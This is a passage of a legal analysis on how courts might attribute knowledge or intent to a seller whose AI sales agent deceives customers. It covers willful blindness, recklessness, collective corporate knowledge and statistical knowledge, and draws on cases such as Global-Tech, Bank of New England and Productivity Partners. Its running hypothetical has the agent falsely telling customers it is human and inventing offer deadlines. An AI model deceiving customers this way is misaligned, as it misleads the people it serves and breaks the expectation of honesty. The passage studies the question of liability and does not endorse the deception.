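A seller that does not want its agent to lie may still have good reason to think it does. In variant (D), the seller's own tests showed that the agent lied, while in variant (C) the seller may have known only that agents with sales targets sometimes deceive people. The doctrines of recklessness and willful blindness deal with people who suspect something bad and carry on. Willful blindness looks more promising for a plaintiff because courts often accept it as proof of knowledge.

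### The copied deep fryer

The leading case is *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB had invented a deep fryer that stayed cool to the touch and patented the design in the United States. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one abroad and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its version infringed any American patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's product. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and gave a favourable opinion. Pentalpha supplied the copies to Sunbeam, which sold them in the United States for less than SEB charged.

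SEB accused Pentalpha of inducing Sunbeam to infringe the patent. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this claim requires the defendant to know that the acts it encourages are infringing. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent when the sales began, but the Court held, by eight votes to one, that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate action to avoid learning of it.

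Pentalpha met both parts of the test. It had researched the market and thought SEB's technology valuable enough to copy. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on many American patents and knew that products made for other countries usually carry no American patent markings. The company's deliberate action was not telling its lawyer about the copying. The justices could think of no motive for that except to let the company deny knowledge later.

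The lower court had used a looser test, "deliberate indifference to a known risk". The U.S. Supreme Court rejected it because it required neither a high probability nor an active effort to stay ignorant. The lower court's test could have covered the many deployers who know there is some risk that their agents will lie and do nothing to find out more, but the Supreme Court's test does not cover them.

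According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court had never before held that willful blindness could replace actual knowledge. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented on this point, arguing that someone who thinks a fact highly probable but concludes that it is not so does not know it. He also doubted that willfully blind people are always as blameworthy as people who know, and compared a lawyer who knowingly arranges perjury with one who avoids learning that his client is lying. He thought legislators should settle such questions.

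Kennedy added that courts rarely need the doctrine, because efforts to avoid the truth are often good evidence that the person already knew it. A plaintiff could use this argument even before a judge who shares Kennedy's doubts about the doctrine. If the seller deleted its chat records just after customers complained, a court could infer that the seller knew what was in them.

### The Model Penal Code's tests

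An older rule in the *Model Penal Code* applies when an offence requires knowledge that a fact exists. It treats a person as knowing the fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. He need not have avoided the truth. Suppose the seller's sales director thinks the agent is probably telling customers that it is human, but she is too busy to check. She has knowledge under the Code, but she is not willfully blind under *Global-Tech* because she has done nothing to stay ignorant.

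The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, combines the two rules in its model criminal jury instructions. The prosecution must prove both the belief and the deliberate avoidance, and a defendant who actually believed that the fact did not exist still lacks knowledge.

The Code's high-probability rule applies to facts that already exist, while future results require practical certainty. Before the launch, the deception of customers is a future result. A week later, the agent may already have lied to customers, and the director's awareness of a high probability that it has is then enough to establish knowledge. The rule can cover more lies the longer the agent runs.

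Recklessness is easier to prove than either kind of knowledge, because a risk can be substantial and unjustifiable even if the bad result is unlikely. A surgeon can justify a 10 percent chance of killing a patient who will otherwise die. The seller has a much weaker reason for exposing customers to lies, and could remove much of the risk that they are misled about who they are talking to with a fixed notice above the chat window. A court might therefore find even a small risk unjustifiable.

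A seller is reckless only if it recognised the risk. The Third Circuit's commentary relies on *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a case about prison conditions, in which the U.S. Supreme Court required an official both to know the facts that pointed to a serious danger and to conclude that the danger existed. A manager who read that AI agents can deceive, but never connected this with the company's own sales agent, would not be reckless in this sense. In some civil cases, courts do not require actual awareness if the danger was obvious.

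### When leaving messages unread is a deliberate action

Failing to read something is normally an omission, and courts differ on whether an omission can satisfy *Global-Tech*. In *United States v. Roberto Macias* (2015), a man who had worked for people-smugglers may not have realised that his new employer was a drug cartel. The federal appeals court in Chicago noted that the law imposes no duty to discover the truth, and saw no evidence that he had taken active steps to avoid learning it. The court gave the example of a man who says "I don't want to know" when offered an explanation of what the gang smuggles.

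The Third Circuit's commentary is more favorable to prosecutors. It cites *United States v. Onque* (2016), in which the court let a jury infer willful blindness from a woman's failure to investigate suspicious transactions and her part in similar ones. On this view, avoidance can be purely psychological, "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". *Onque* is not binding precedent, but a footnote in *Global-Tech* lists a similar formula among those the Court regards as broadly consistent with its own. Under that formula, ignorance is deliberate if a person saw facts that made crime particularly likely and "intentionally failed to investigate".

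The two approaches are more similar than they seem because both require strong suspicion and a decision to remain ignorant. If nobody read a seller's chats, the reason therefore matters as much as the fact that they went unread.

The most innocent reason for not reading the messages is volume. At two minutes each, reading the 100,000 chats would take more than 3,300 hours, or about twenty people working full time for the month. A seller that deploys an agent to avoid that expense is saving money rather than avoiding the truth. But volume does not explain why nobody read even a sample, or searched the records for customers asking "are you a real person?" A seller that already suspected lies, and could have confirmed them in ten minutes, would find it harder to use volume as an excuse. Even then, a court that follows *Macias* would look for an active step to avoid learning the truth.

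Switching off chat records is an action, so the dispute turns to why the seller did it. A seller might want to save storage costs or protect customers' privacy. The privacy reason can be genuine, because Californians regularly sue companies for recording their chats. It is less convincing if the seller kept records for a year and stopped the week after a customer complained that the agent had lied. If the software never kept records, the plaintiff can again point only to an omission.

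In *United States v. Chogsom* (2019), another Chicago appeal summarized by Justia, a businessman named Tantchev had shipped stolen cars in containers. He inspected the containers less carefully than he inspected things in another part of his business, and the judges allowed the jury to infer that he had deliberately looked away. A plaintiff could make the same comparison if a seller samples 2 percent of its human workers' calls and none of its AI agent's chats. The plaintiff's case is even stronger if the seller used to sample the agent's chats and stopped when reviewers began to find lies.

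The plaintiff may not need to prove willful blindness in that situation. A 2 percent sample would contain about twelve false claims to be human, so whoever read the results knew that the agent had lied. The doctrine is more useful for the later chats, which nobody sampled. The seller cannot claim ignorance of their contents if it cancelled the review to avoid finding out.

An unopened warning from the software vendor is harder to judge. Suppose the vendor sends an email warning that the model often claims to be human. If the subject line is "October product news", a manager who ignores it has no particular suspicion. If the subject line is "Your agent is lying to customers", the manager has learned most of the message without opening it, and leaving it closed looks more like the hypothetical refusal in Macias. A manager who set up a rule to delete all the vendor's safety notices would have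 taken an action, but the plaintiff would still have to show that the manager expected bad news about this agent.

The Third Circuit's examples suggest that courts look at the whole pattern of a defendant's conduct. In *United States v. Brodie* (2005), a businessman accused of trading illegally with Cuba worked at a company where people used code words for the island. He seemed to have tried to avoid seeing any direct reference to it, and he never followed up on his own instruction to check that the company was not trading there. A seller that tells its staff to make sure its agent is honest, but never asks what they found, would be in a similar position if it had strong reason to suspect that the agent was dishonest.

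### What Kroger knew about its chatbot

A California privacy case shows how much evidence a judge may want before treating a company as knowing what its chatbot does. Valenzuela, who had visited the supermarket chain Kroger's website, sued under section 631(a) of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, alleging that Kroger had helped its chat software supplier, Emplifi, eavesdrop on conversations. Canter and Ferver report in *Appellate Guidance Needed on California Chatbot Litigation* that she had to explain plausibly how Kroger had either breached a duty of its own or known that Emplifi was breaching one. Judge Dolly Gee dismissed the claim in March 2025.

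FBT Gibbons' *Strike Three*, a law firm's account of the ruling, describes three arguments about knowledge that Gee rejected. Valenzuela argued that Kroger should have known that Emplifi harvested data because the chatbot was so quick and cheap to set up. She pointed to Emplifi's advertising, which said the bot "mimics the look and feel of the customer's own brand". She also alleged that Emplifi advertised sharing chat data with Facebook Messenger, but the documents she cited contradicted this. She argued in the alternative that the law required no knowledge, which Gee also rejected. The relevant part of section 631(a) does not mention a mental state, so Gee applied California's ordinary rule for helping someone else commit an intentional wrong.

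The ruling would help the seller in (C). If cheapness and marketing language did not make it plausible that Kroger knew about eavesdropping, a general reputation for deception probably does not show that a seller knew about its own agent's lies. The ruling also weakens one argument against the seller in (B), since knowing that software will look like part of the company is different from knowing that it will mislead people.

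But Kroger had less opportunity than the seller to discover the wrongdoing. Lehman and Venglarik, two lawyers who wrote about the case, emphasise that Kroger had no outward sign of what Emplifi's chatbot would do with the data. The seller's agent makes its false statements in conversations on the seller's site, where an employee could discover them by asking the agent a question. Emplifi was also a separate company whose wrongdoing Valenzuela had to connect to Kroger, whereas an AI agent is the seller's own tool.

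Other judges may require less. In a similar suit against the insurer Nationwide, a different judge of the same court let the claim continue. Crowell's *Chatbot Lawsuits Push Calif. Courts to Rethink Wiretap Law* attributes this partly to allegations that the vendor could intercept messages in real time and had a business reason to do so. Neither judge decided what the company actually knew, because both were considering only whether the plaintiffs had alleged enough. The National Law Review notes that Gee's ruling does not bind other courts.

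### Nearly certain in general, unlikely in particular

Even a seller with good information about its agent may know only how often the agent lies. In the running example, 0.6 percent of chats contain a false claim to be human, and 0.2 percent also contain a false deadline. If each chat independently has a chance p of containing a false statement, the chance that at least one of n chats contains one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

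| Kind of lie | Chance in one chat | Expected number in 1,000 chats | Chance of at least one in 1,000 chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | 0.6% | 6 | 99.8% |
| False identity and false deadline | 0.2% | 2 | 86.5% |

Over the month's 100,000 chats, both figures in the last column would be practically 100 percent. The seller can therefore be almost sure that the agent will deceive some customers, while correctly thinking that it will probably be honest with the next one.

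The calculation assumes that the seller knows the rate. A seller that has run no tests might think there is a 50 percent chance that its agent never lies and a 50 percent chance that it lies in 1.2 percent of chats. The average is still 0.6 percent, but the chance of at least one lie in 1,000 chats is only about 50 percent, because the agent may never lie. More chats would hardly change this. The argument from large numbers is therefore much stronger against the seller in (D), whose tests had shown that the agent lied, than against the seller in (C).

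The 0.6 percent is also an average over two groups. In the example, customers who never ask whether the agent is human face no risk of a false answer. The 5,000 who do ask face a 12 percent risk, though they are still far more likely to hear the truth than a lie.

A seller can believe that its agent lies without having any idea which chats contain the lies. *Global-Tech* did not raise this problem, because SEB's patent covered every fryer that Pentalpha copied, so believing that the patent existed meant believing that all the sales infringed it.

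The federal appeals court in Manhattan considered a more similar situation in *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010). The jeweller Tiffany showed that the auction site eBay knew many of the "Tiffany" goods listed there were counterfeit. The judges held that this general knowledge did not make eBay responsible for its users' trademark infringement, because eBay had to know about particular listings to be responsible. They added that a company with reason to suspect infringement cannot protect itself by looking away from the particular transactions. They did not think eBay had done this, since it ran a costly anti-fraud programme and removed listings when Tiffany reported them.

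Under that approach, a seller that knows only its agent's error rate does not know about any particular lie, but it could be willfully blind if it deliberately avoids the records that would identify specific lies. The comparison is slightly too favorable to the seller, because eBay's users were independent people, while the AI agent's messages are the seller's own statements.

### The dispute over statistical knowledge

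The law professor Kenneth Simons gave the problem its fullest treatment in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He contrasts knowing that an act will harm a particular person with knowing that an activity will very likely harm somebody. A driver who goes through a junction knowing that he will hit a pedestrian has the first kind of knowledge. A construction company that expects some of its workers to be injured has only the second, which Simons calls statistical knowledge. The law usually treats the company much more leniently, and Simons thinks this is surprisingly hard to justify.

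He defends the distinction with qualifications. Roughly, he thinks it is worse to knowingly impose a concentrated risk on one person or a small group than to spread small risks across many people. Repeating a low-risk act does not make it a knowing wrong merely because the risks add up. Commentary in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law on civil wrongs, would similarly limit the rule that treats substantial certainty as intent to cases where the defendant expects to harm a particular victim, or someone in a small group within a localised area. Thousands of online customers across California are too many and too dispersed to be such a group.

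A literal reading of the *Model Penal Code*'s test of practical certainty leads to the opposite view. If the conduct is running the agent for a month, and the result is that somebody believes a lie, the seller in (D) meets the test. This reading has some moral appeal, because the 600 customers were lied to and would take little comfort in the fact that the seller could not have predicted their names.

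Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan would largely avoid the dispute. In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), they argue that blame depends on the risks a person believes he is imposing and his reasons for imposing them, and they would not give purpose, knowledge and recklessness separate roles. On their view, the seller's blame in (D) depends on how much deception it expected and why it launched anyway. That may be a good account of blame, but a court applying a statute that names a mental state has to decide whether the defendant had it.

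For a statute that requires knowledge, Simons's position seems the most workable. The literal reading would cover even a careful deployer whose agent lied once in a million chats. It would also treat two sellers with equally honest agents differently because one had more customers. A recklessness standard works better in these cases because a court can consider how large the risk was and how easily the seller could have reduced it.

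The choice makes less difference under section 17941, because a seller's purpose does not depend on how likely the deception is. A man who shoots at his enemy from a mile away intends to kill him, even if he will almost certainly miss. A seller that wants its agent to fool customers likewise has that purpose even if the agent succeeds in only 0.6 percent of chats. If the seller would prefer to prevent the deception, it lacks that purpose, even when it is 99.8 percent certain that the deception will happen.

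### Whether willful blindness can prove purpose

Courts accept willful blindness as a substitute for knowledge, but no authority clearly accepts it as a substitute for purpose. The closest is a statement by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, that the federal appeals courts "are uniform in approving willful blindness instructions for specific intent criminal offenses". Federal Tax Crimes (2019), a lawyer's blog, quotes the statement. A plaintiff might cite it as a rule that willful blindness proves specific intent.

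A crime of specific intent usually requires both knowledge and purpose, and a judge can instruct jurors on willful blindness only as a way to prove knowledge. The Third Circuit states this limit explicitly, relying on its decision in *United States v. Stadtmauer* (2010). The defendant in that case was closely involved in running several partnerships but spent very little time reviewing their tax returns and never asked questions about them. Willful blindness could prove that he knew the returns were false and that he knew the law prohibited filing them, but not that he acted with the purpose of violating the law.

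Fraud trials work the same way. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a willful blindness instruction in the trial of Carrie Musselman, a chiropractor convicted of defrauding Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. According to Law.co's *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026), she billed a temporary adhesive pain device under a code for surgically implanted ones. The instruction helps prosecutors prove knowledge when someone in her position avoids learning what a billing code means. They must still prove intent to defraud, although jurors may readily infer it from a profitable scheme.

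A plaintiff suing under the bot law could best use willful blindness as evidence of purpose. People seldom go out of their way to avoid learning about something they would want to stop. If the seller turned off its records because managers suspected that the lies were raising sales, this would suggest that they wanted the lies to continue. But the evidence of purpose would be their reason for turning off the records, not the resulting ignorance, since a manager might also avoid the records out of laziness or because she feared the cost of repairing the agent.

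Willful blindness could also fill a smaller gap in a plaintiff's case under section 17941, which requires the deployer to aim at "knowingly" deceiving people about the content of the communication. Suppose the seller gave its agent a human identity so that customers would trust its claims about offers, strongly suspected that the claims were false, and deliberately avoided checking. The plaintiff could argue that the seller meant to make customers believe the claims and that its willful blindness counts as knowledge that they were false. The seller would answer that the section requires the deployer to aim at the deception itself, and that it merely hoped customers would buy. The plaintiff's argument is reasonable, but it depends on separate evidence of why the seller chose the human identity.

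A California court would not have to apply *Global-Tech*, because that case interpreted a federal patent statute. Kennedy's objection to expanding a statute by analogy would also be stronger here, since the legislature narrowed the bot law in response to complaints about free speech.

### Recklessness in fraud law

Other laws against deception do treat recklessness as enough for liability. The classic authority is *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of an English tramway company stated in a prospectus that it had the right to use steam power, but it needed government consent, which it did not get for most of the line. The company failed, and an investor sued for deceit. Lord Herschell said that a false statement is fraudulent if the person makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". The directors were not liable because they honestly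 believed what they had written, however unreasonable that belief was.

This rule is hard to apply to a message nobody read. The directors knew what their prospectus said, but nobody at the seller knew that the agent had written "this offer ends tonight", so nobody there believed or disbelieved it. A plaintiff could argue that the seller issued the statement without believing it was true. The seller would reply that it trusted its agent to tell the truth, as an employer trusts a salesman. That reply is plausible if the seller had no warnings, but weak if it had seen the agent invent deadlines in tests and launched it without fixing the problem.

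California's law of deceit also covers statements made recklessly, without regard for their truth. The customer must still show that the defendant intended him to rely on the statement, that he reasonably did so, and that it harmed him. A seller wants customers to rely on what its sales agent tells them about an offer. The 200 customers who heard about the false deadline might therefore have a claim in deceit if the seller was reckless about such statements, even without proof that it wanted any statement to be false.

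The federal False Claims Act, which punishes false requests for government money, goes further. It defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and it requires no proof of specific intent to defraud. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the test depends on what the defendant actually thought and believed. A company meets that test if it is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that its claims are false and submits them anyway. If a clinic had been warned that its AI agent often used the wrong codes, but still let it send Medicare bills that nobody read, the government would not need to prove that the clinic wanted the errors.

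Section 17941 has no definition like the one in the False Claims Act, and it does not mention recklessness or deliberate ignorance. Its phrases about purpose describe almost exactly the specific intent that Congress chose not to require in that Act. A court that read recklessness into the section would be adding an alternative that legislators know how to write when they want it.

### Variants (B), (C) and (D)

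The seller in (B) does not need to read any chats to know that its agent has a human name and photograph. It may well be reckless about customers mistaking the agent for a person, because it chose features likely to cause that mistake and did not instruct the agent to correct it. If other evidence shows that the seller chose those features to make false offers more believable, willful blindness could help prove that it knew the offers were false. Without that evidence, the human identity and the unread chats do not prove the purposes in section 17941.

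The seller in (C) is the hardest to hold responsible. Publicity about deceptive AI agents does not show that the seller recognised a serious risk in its own agent, and leaving the chats unread is not in itself a deliberate action to stay ignorant. But if the seller received several credible complaints and then switched off its records to avoid confirming them, a court could treat it as knowing about the lies in later chats. It would still lack an intent to mislead, unless it switched off the records because it wanted the lies to continue.

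The seller in (D) looked for the problem and found it, so it was not willfully blind. Because it knew that its agent sometimes lied, it is the most likely of the three to be reckless about false claims to be human. Whether it was reckless depends on how often the agent lied in the tests and what the seller did next. If the seller added a fixed notice and continued to check a sample of chats, the remaining risk might be justifiable. If it changed nothing because a delay would have cost a week's sales, the risk was probably not justifiable. Its instruction to disclose is evidence against an intent to mislead, and the tests provide no evidence about invented deadlines.

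A law that accepts recklessness gives sellers a reason not to test their agents, because testing may leave the seller in (D) worse off than the seller in (C), which never tested. Willful blindness only partly corrects this, because it covers a seller that suspects the truth and avoids confirming it, but not one that never suspected it. Section 17941 gives neither seller much reason to test, since discovering an unwanted lie does not create the intent the law requires.

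## What a company knows when no single employee knows it

The seller in (D) knows about the lies because its own tests revealed them. In a large company, however, the people who test an agent may never speak to the people who choose its name or decide when to launch it. Each can truthfully say that she knew only some of the facts. Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, a court treats the company as knowing everything its employees separately know.

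### Thirty-one cash withdrawals

The leading opinion is Judge Bownes's in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). American banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough went to one branch of the bank 31 times. Each time he handed a teller two to four checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with a single bundle of more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. A jury convicted the bank of 31 felonies for willfully failing to report them.

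The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank knew everything its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank complained that this let the jury convict it for having a poor communications network. Bownes called the instruction "not only proper but necessary". He replied that large companies split their operations into small parts, and that a company cannot plead innocence on the ground that no one person put the information together.

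To convict the bank of a willful violation, the jury had to find that it knew the rule and specifically intended to disobey it. The trial judge told the jurors they could find that intent if an employee, while doing her job, had willfully failed to file a report. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable but once decided not to report McDonough because he was "a good customer". The jurors could also find intent if the failure resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference", which they could judge from how the bank informed its staff, checked their work and responded to warnings. Employees had speculated that McDonough was a bookie, and the jury could conclude that they should at least have asked whether his withdrawals were reportable. Bownes held that the evidence of willfulness was sufficient.

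The jury could therefore pool what the employees knew, but the judge did not tell it to pool what they intended. Murphy's decision showed one person's intent, while organisational indifference was a judgment about how the bank behaved as a whole. The indifference ground worked against the bank because courts read "willfully" in regulatory statutes to include disregard of the statute's requirements. A plaintiff suing the seller in (C) would have to prove more, because section 17941 requires an intent to mislead, and a company can be indifferent to whether customers are misled without wanting them to be.

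The case is also weaker support for pooling than its fame suggests. Two head tellers knew both how McDonough withdrew his money and that the bank had reporting duties, so the jurors had little need to combine what different employees knew. They acquitted both tellers and McDonough, and convicted only the bank. Perhaps they relied on the bank's indifference as an institution, or were just reluctant to convict individuals.

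### Scraps of innocent knowledge

The main decision against pooling employees' knowledge is *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation*, which Judge Tatel (2010) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The company (SAIC) advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling radioactive materials and repeatedly certified that it had no conflicts of interest. Meanwhile, it was working for two other companies on a project that involved such recycling, and one of its vice presidents was on the board of a trade association that campaigned on the subject. A jury found that SAIC had knowingly made 60 false claims for payment and 17 false statements, and the trial court ordered it to pay about $6.5 million.

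The trial judge told the jurors to combine the knowledge of all SAIC's employees into "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, they could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. Tatel's court threw out the False Claims Act verdict because this instruction could have let the jury treat a failure of communication as fraud, with triple damages. The jury could have found SAIC liable even if no individual knew about both the government contract and the other clients, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court ordered a new trial rather than clearing SAIC, because there was enough evidence for a properly instructed jury to find that particular employees had known.

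Tatel also answered Bownes's worry that companies could avoid liability by dividing up information. He reasoned that the False Claims Act already deals with this, because the government can try to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard if a contractor's structure kept it from learning the truth. That answer is less convincing for section 17941, which offers neither alternative.

The decision is still bad for a plaintiff under the bot law. Tatel thought pooling employees' knowledge was too loose even for a statute that requires no specific intent. His court had already been sceptical of pooling for more demanding mental states. In a 1996 case against Air France, it said that several employees' negligence cannot add up to wrongful corporate intent. In a 2009 case against Philip Morris, it doubted that a court could infer intent to defraud merely because a company's public statements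 contradicted what its employees collectively knew.

### Whose mind counts in a securities case

Investors who sue a company for fraud face this problem from the start. Since 1995, a federal statute has required their complaint to state facts that raise a "strong inference" of scienter, usually before they have seen the company's internal documents. Federal appeals courts disagree about whose scienter the complaint must describe.

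In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), investors accused an insurance software and services company of misleading them about its business. The Fifth Circuit looked for scienter in the officials who made, ordered or approved a statement, or supplied information or wording for it, rather than in the collective knowledge of all the company's employees. It was following the common law of fraud, under which an employee's honest statement is not fraudulent just because a colleague knew it was false.

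The Sixth Circuit used a longer list of people whose knowledge could count as the company's in *In re Omnicare* (2014), though the investors who sued still lost. They alleged that Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, claimed to be obeying the law when its internal audits suggested otherwise. The court's list included anyone who issued, prepared, reviewed or approved a statement. It also included senior managers and directors who tolerated or recklessly disregarded a false statement afterwards, so that they could not escape liability by letting others make the statements.

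The Seventh Circuit was more generous to investors in *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008). Tellabs made equipment for fibre-optic networks and had allegedly told investors that demand for its main product was strong when sales were falling. Judge Richard Posner let the case continue. He was wary of inferring collective intent, because a junior employee's mistake can end up in a statement by an executive who was at worst careless. But he thought investors need not name the culprit if the falsehood is dramatic enough. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, somebody who approved the announcement must have known it was false.

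In *Teamsters Local 445 v. Dynex Capital* (2008), the Second Circuit borrowed Posner's example. Investors alleged that Dynex had misled them about bonds backed by loans on manufactured homes. The court agreed that they could sue the company without identifying a guilty officer. But it found that their complaint did not support a strong inference that anyone whose intent counted as the company's had acted with scienter.

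The Second, Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits all require at least one culpable person and would not find an intent to deceive by combining what several innocent people knew. The Fifth and Sixth look for the culpable person among particular people connected with the statement, while the Second and Seventh let a plaintiff infer from the whole situation that such a person exists. In *Glazer Capital v. Magistri* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, left open an inference like Posner's but did not apply it to the case.

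Posner's inference depends on people at the company drafting and approving its announcements, so a wildly false sales figure suggests that somebody lied. Nobody approves an AI agent's individual messages, so even an outrageous lie in a chat is poor evidence that anyone at the company knew about it. The inference is stronger for the fixed parts of the product. If every chat opens with "Hi, I'm Emma from our Fresno office" and the company has no Fresno office, somebody probably approved that line, and a plaintiff could rely on the inference before finding out who did.

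### A tester, a marketer and a lawyer

Suppose the subscription seller employs three people who never tell one another what they know. A tester knows that the agent claims to be human and invents deadlines. A marketer gave the agent its human name and photograph. A lawyer knows what section 17941 prohibits.

A court that followed *Bank of New England* could treat the company as knowing everything the three of them know. The lawyer's knowledge matters least, because section 17941 does not require a deployer to know that the statute exists, whereas the bank had to know about its duty to report. The other two people's knowledge would mean the company knew both that it had made the agent look human and that the agent was telling customers it was human, so it could not claim to be unaware of the deception.

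The company would still lack the required purpose. The tester may have wanted the agent fixed, the marketer may have wanted it to seem friendly, and the lawyer may have wanted the company to obey the law. Together, these aims do not amount to an intent to mislead. The English judge Patrick Devlin dealt with a similar argument in *Armstrong v Strain* (1951). The owner of a bungalow knew it had subsided, but his estate agent did not and gave the buyers a reassuring account of its condition. Devlin held that adding one innocent state of mind to another does not produce a dishonest one.

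Pooling could matter more if one employee had a guilty purpose but lacked a piece of knowledge. Suppose the marketer chose the human identity so that customers would mistake the agent for a person and believe what it said about offers. She thinks the offers are genuine, but the tester knows the deadlines are invented. A plaintiff would combine the marketer's purpose with the tester's knowledge to argue that the company meant to deceive customers "knowingly" about the content.

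A judge who accepted Bownes's reasoning might allow this, but one who preferred Tatel's or Devlin's would answer that no single person at the company both wanted customers to believe something and knew it was false. The second view fits section 17941's chain of purposes better, because it is hard to say that anyone pursued one purpose for the sake of the next if different people held those purposes.

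### Facts that exist only in the agent's logs

In the original example no employee has read any of the chats, so the 600 false answers may exist only in the agent's records. The instruction in *Bank of New England* covered what employees know. Software is neither an employee nor a legal agent, so on a straightforward reading a fact on a server is not part of the company's knowledge until a person learns it. A manager can learn the most important fact about the chats without reading them, by seeing a report that the agent answers 12 percent of identity questions falsely.

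*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) proposes formal measures of what a company can know through its AI and retrieval systems. Roughly, the more easily those systems can produce a reliable answer, the stronger the case that the company knows it. On that approach, the seller might know about the false claims to be human, because a search for customers who asked "are you a real person?" would find many of those claims in seconds. The invented deadlines would take more work to find, because the software would have to compare each claim with the real terms of the offer.

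A capacity to find out resembles constructive knowledge, the legal term for what a person should have known. Tatel objected to pooling because it imposed liability for a loose kind of constructive knowledge, and the same objection applies to measuring knowledge by the capacity to find out. Even if a court accepted this measure, it would establish only what the seller knew.

Collective knowledge doesn't help against a deployer who works alone. If one woman runs the subscription business by herself, the pool contains only what she knows. This is awkward because a company with fifty employees could know more than she does about an identical agent telling the same lies. The gap matters more now that one person can hold 100,000 sales conversations a month without hiring anybody.

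### Treating software as part of the company's mind

Some scholars think courts should look for a company's mental state in its software as well as its staff. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, argues that the law must sometimes treat companies as knowing the information on their servers and intending the decisions of their automated systems. He bases this on the extended mind thesis, a philosophical theory that the mind includes any system that sufficiently assists thought. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers illustrated it with the example of a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up the way other people consult their memories.

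Diamantis's practical argument, which he summarised for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), is about incentives. The law usually defines a company's mental state by its employees' mental states, so a company that replaces employees with algorithms may escape liability for wrongs that require knowledge or purpose. That gives it a reason to deploy software before testing it properly. Diamantis accepts that existing law works if an employee deliberately designs an algorithm to break the law, as in variant (A), but he expects most cases to have no such employee.

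He proposes that if a company uses an algorithm to do an employee's job, the law should treat the company as having the same mental state as one whose employees behave in the same way. He thinks this would avoid having to claim that software has a mind of its own.

Parity works fairly well for the 200 invented deadlines in variant (C). If human sales staff had invented them to close sales, a court could find that the staff intended to deceive customers and impute that intent to their employer. Parity works badly for the 600 claims to be human, because a human salesman who says he is human is telling the truth. A court could instead compare the agent to staff who pose as independent customers, but the outcome would then depend largely on which comparison the court chose.

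The court would also have to decide whether the pattern of behaviour shows deception or error. Human staff make honest mistakes about deadlines, and Li and colleagues could not establish whether most of the false claims in their simulated businesses were deliberate. The timing of the false deadlines might help. If 180 of the 200 appeared just after a customer hesitated, they would look like a sales tactic, whereas an even spread through the chats would look more like error.

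Even a clear tactic would be the agent's, not the seller's. But parity would treat the agent's conduct as evidence of the seller's own mind. This would substantially change the law and could make the seller in (D) liable, just as an employer can be liable for a disobedient salesman.

### Reading intentions from a company's systems

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, argues instead in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025) that a company has no natural mind and therefore acts deliberately through its systems of conduct, policies and practices. On this theory, which she calls systems intentionality, those systems both reveal and embody the company's intentions, so a court does not have to find an employee who held them.

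Bant usually illustrates this with a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe shows an intention to bake a cake, whether she beats the eggs by hand, uses a machine or has a helper who secretly hopes the cake will fail. If she claims to be making a cake but produces pancakes, Bant starts by assuming that she is using a pancake recipe. The cook can try to prove that the pancakes were a mistake, caused by a broken food processor, for example. But if she keeps producing pancakes and changes nothing, it becomes unavoidable to conclude that she means to make them.

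Bant distinguishes between general and specific intention. A company that runs a system has a general intention to run it, and she presumes that it knows the features the system needs to work. Whether it specifically intends a particular result depends on the system's characteristics, including its default settings, the steps it leaves out and how the company responds when something goes wrong. For automated tools, Bant would examine the settings and parameters instead of searching for a responsible programmer.

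Courts infer a person's actual state of mind from her conduct, but Bant would have them interpret a company's system from the outside. The woman in her kitchen would therefore have a good defence if the court believed her testimony that she never meant to deceive anyone. A company with the same system could not rely on its managers' sincerity in the same way.

### The college that removed its safeguards

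Bant's theory reached the High Court, Australia's highest court, in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners, trading as Captain Cook College, sold online vocational courses. The government paid students' fees directly to the college, and each student then owed the government the fee plus 20 percent. The college knew that the agents who recruited its students might sign up people who were unsuitable or did not realise they were enrolling. To reduce this risk, its staff phoned new students to check their enrolments, and withdrew those who never used the course and could not be reached.

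In September 2015, with its market share falling, the college removed both safeguards. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot wrote in their joint judgment, quoted in barnoldlaw's *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024), that the college knew this would make unsuitable enrolments more likely. Australia's consumer regulator accused the college of "unconscionable" conduct, which roughly means conduct so far outside acceptable commercial behaviour that it offends conscience.

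The college argued that it had not intended the risks to materialise, but all seven judges ruled against it. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* explains that the conduct was unconscionable even without evidence that the decision makers wanted students to suffer.

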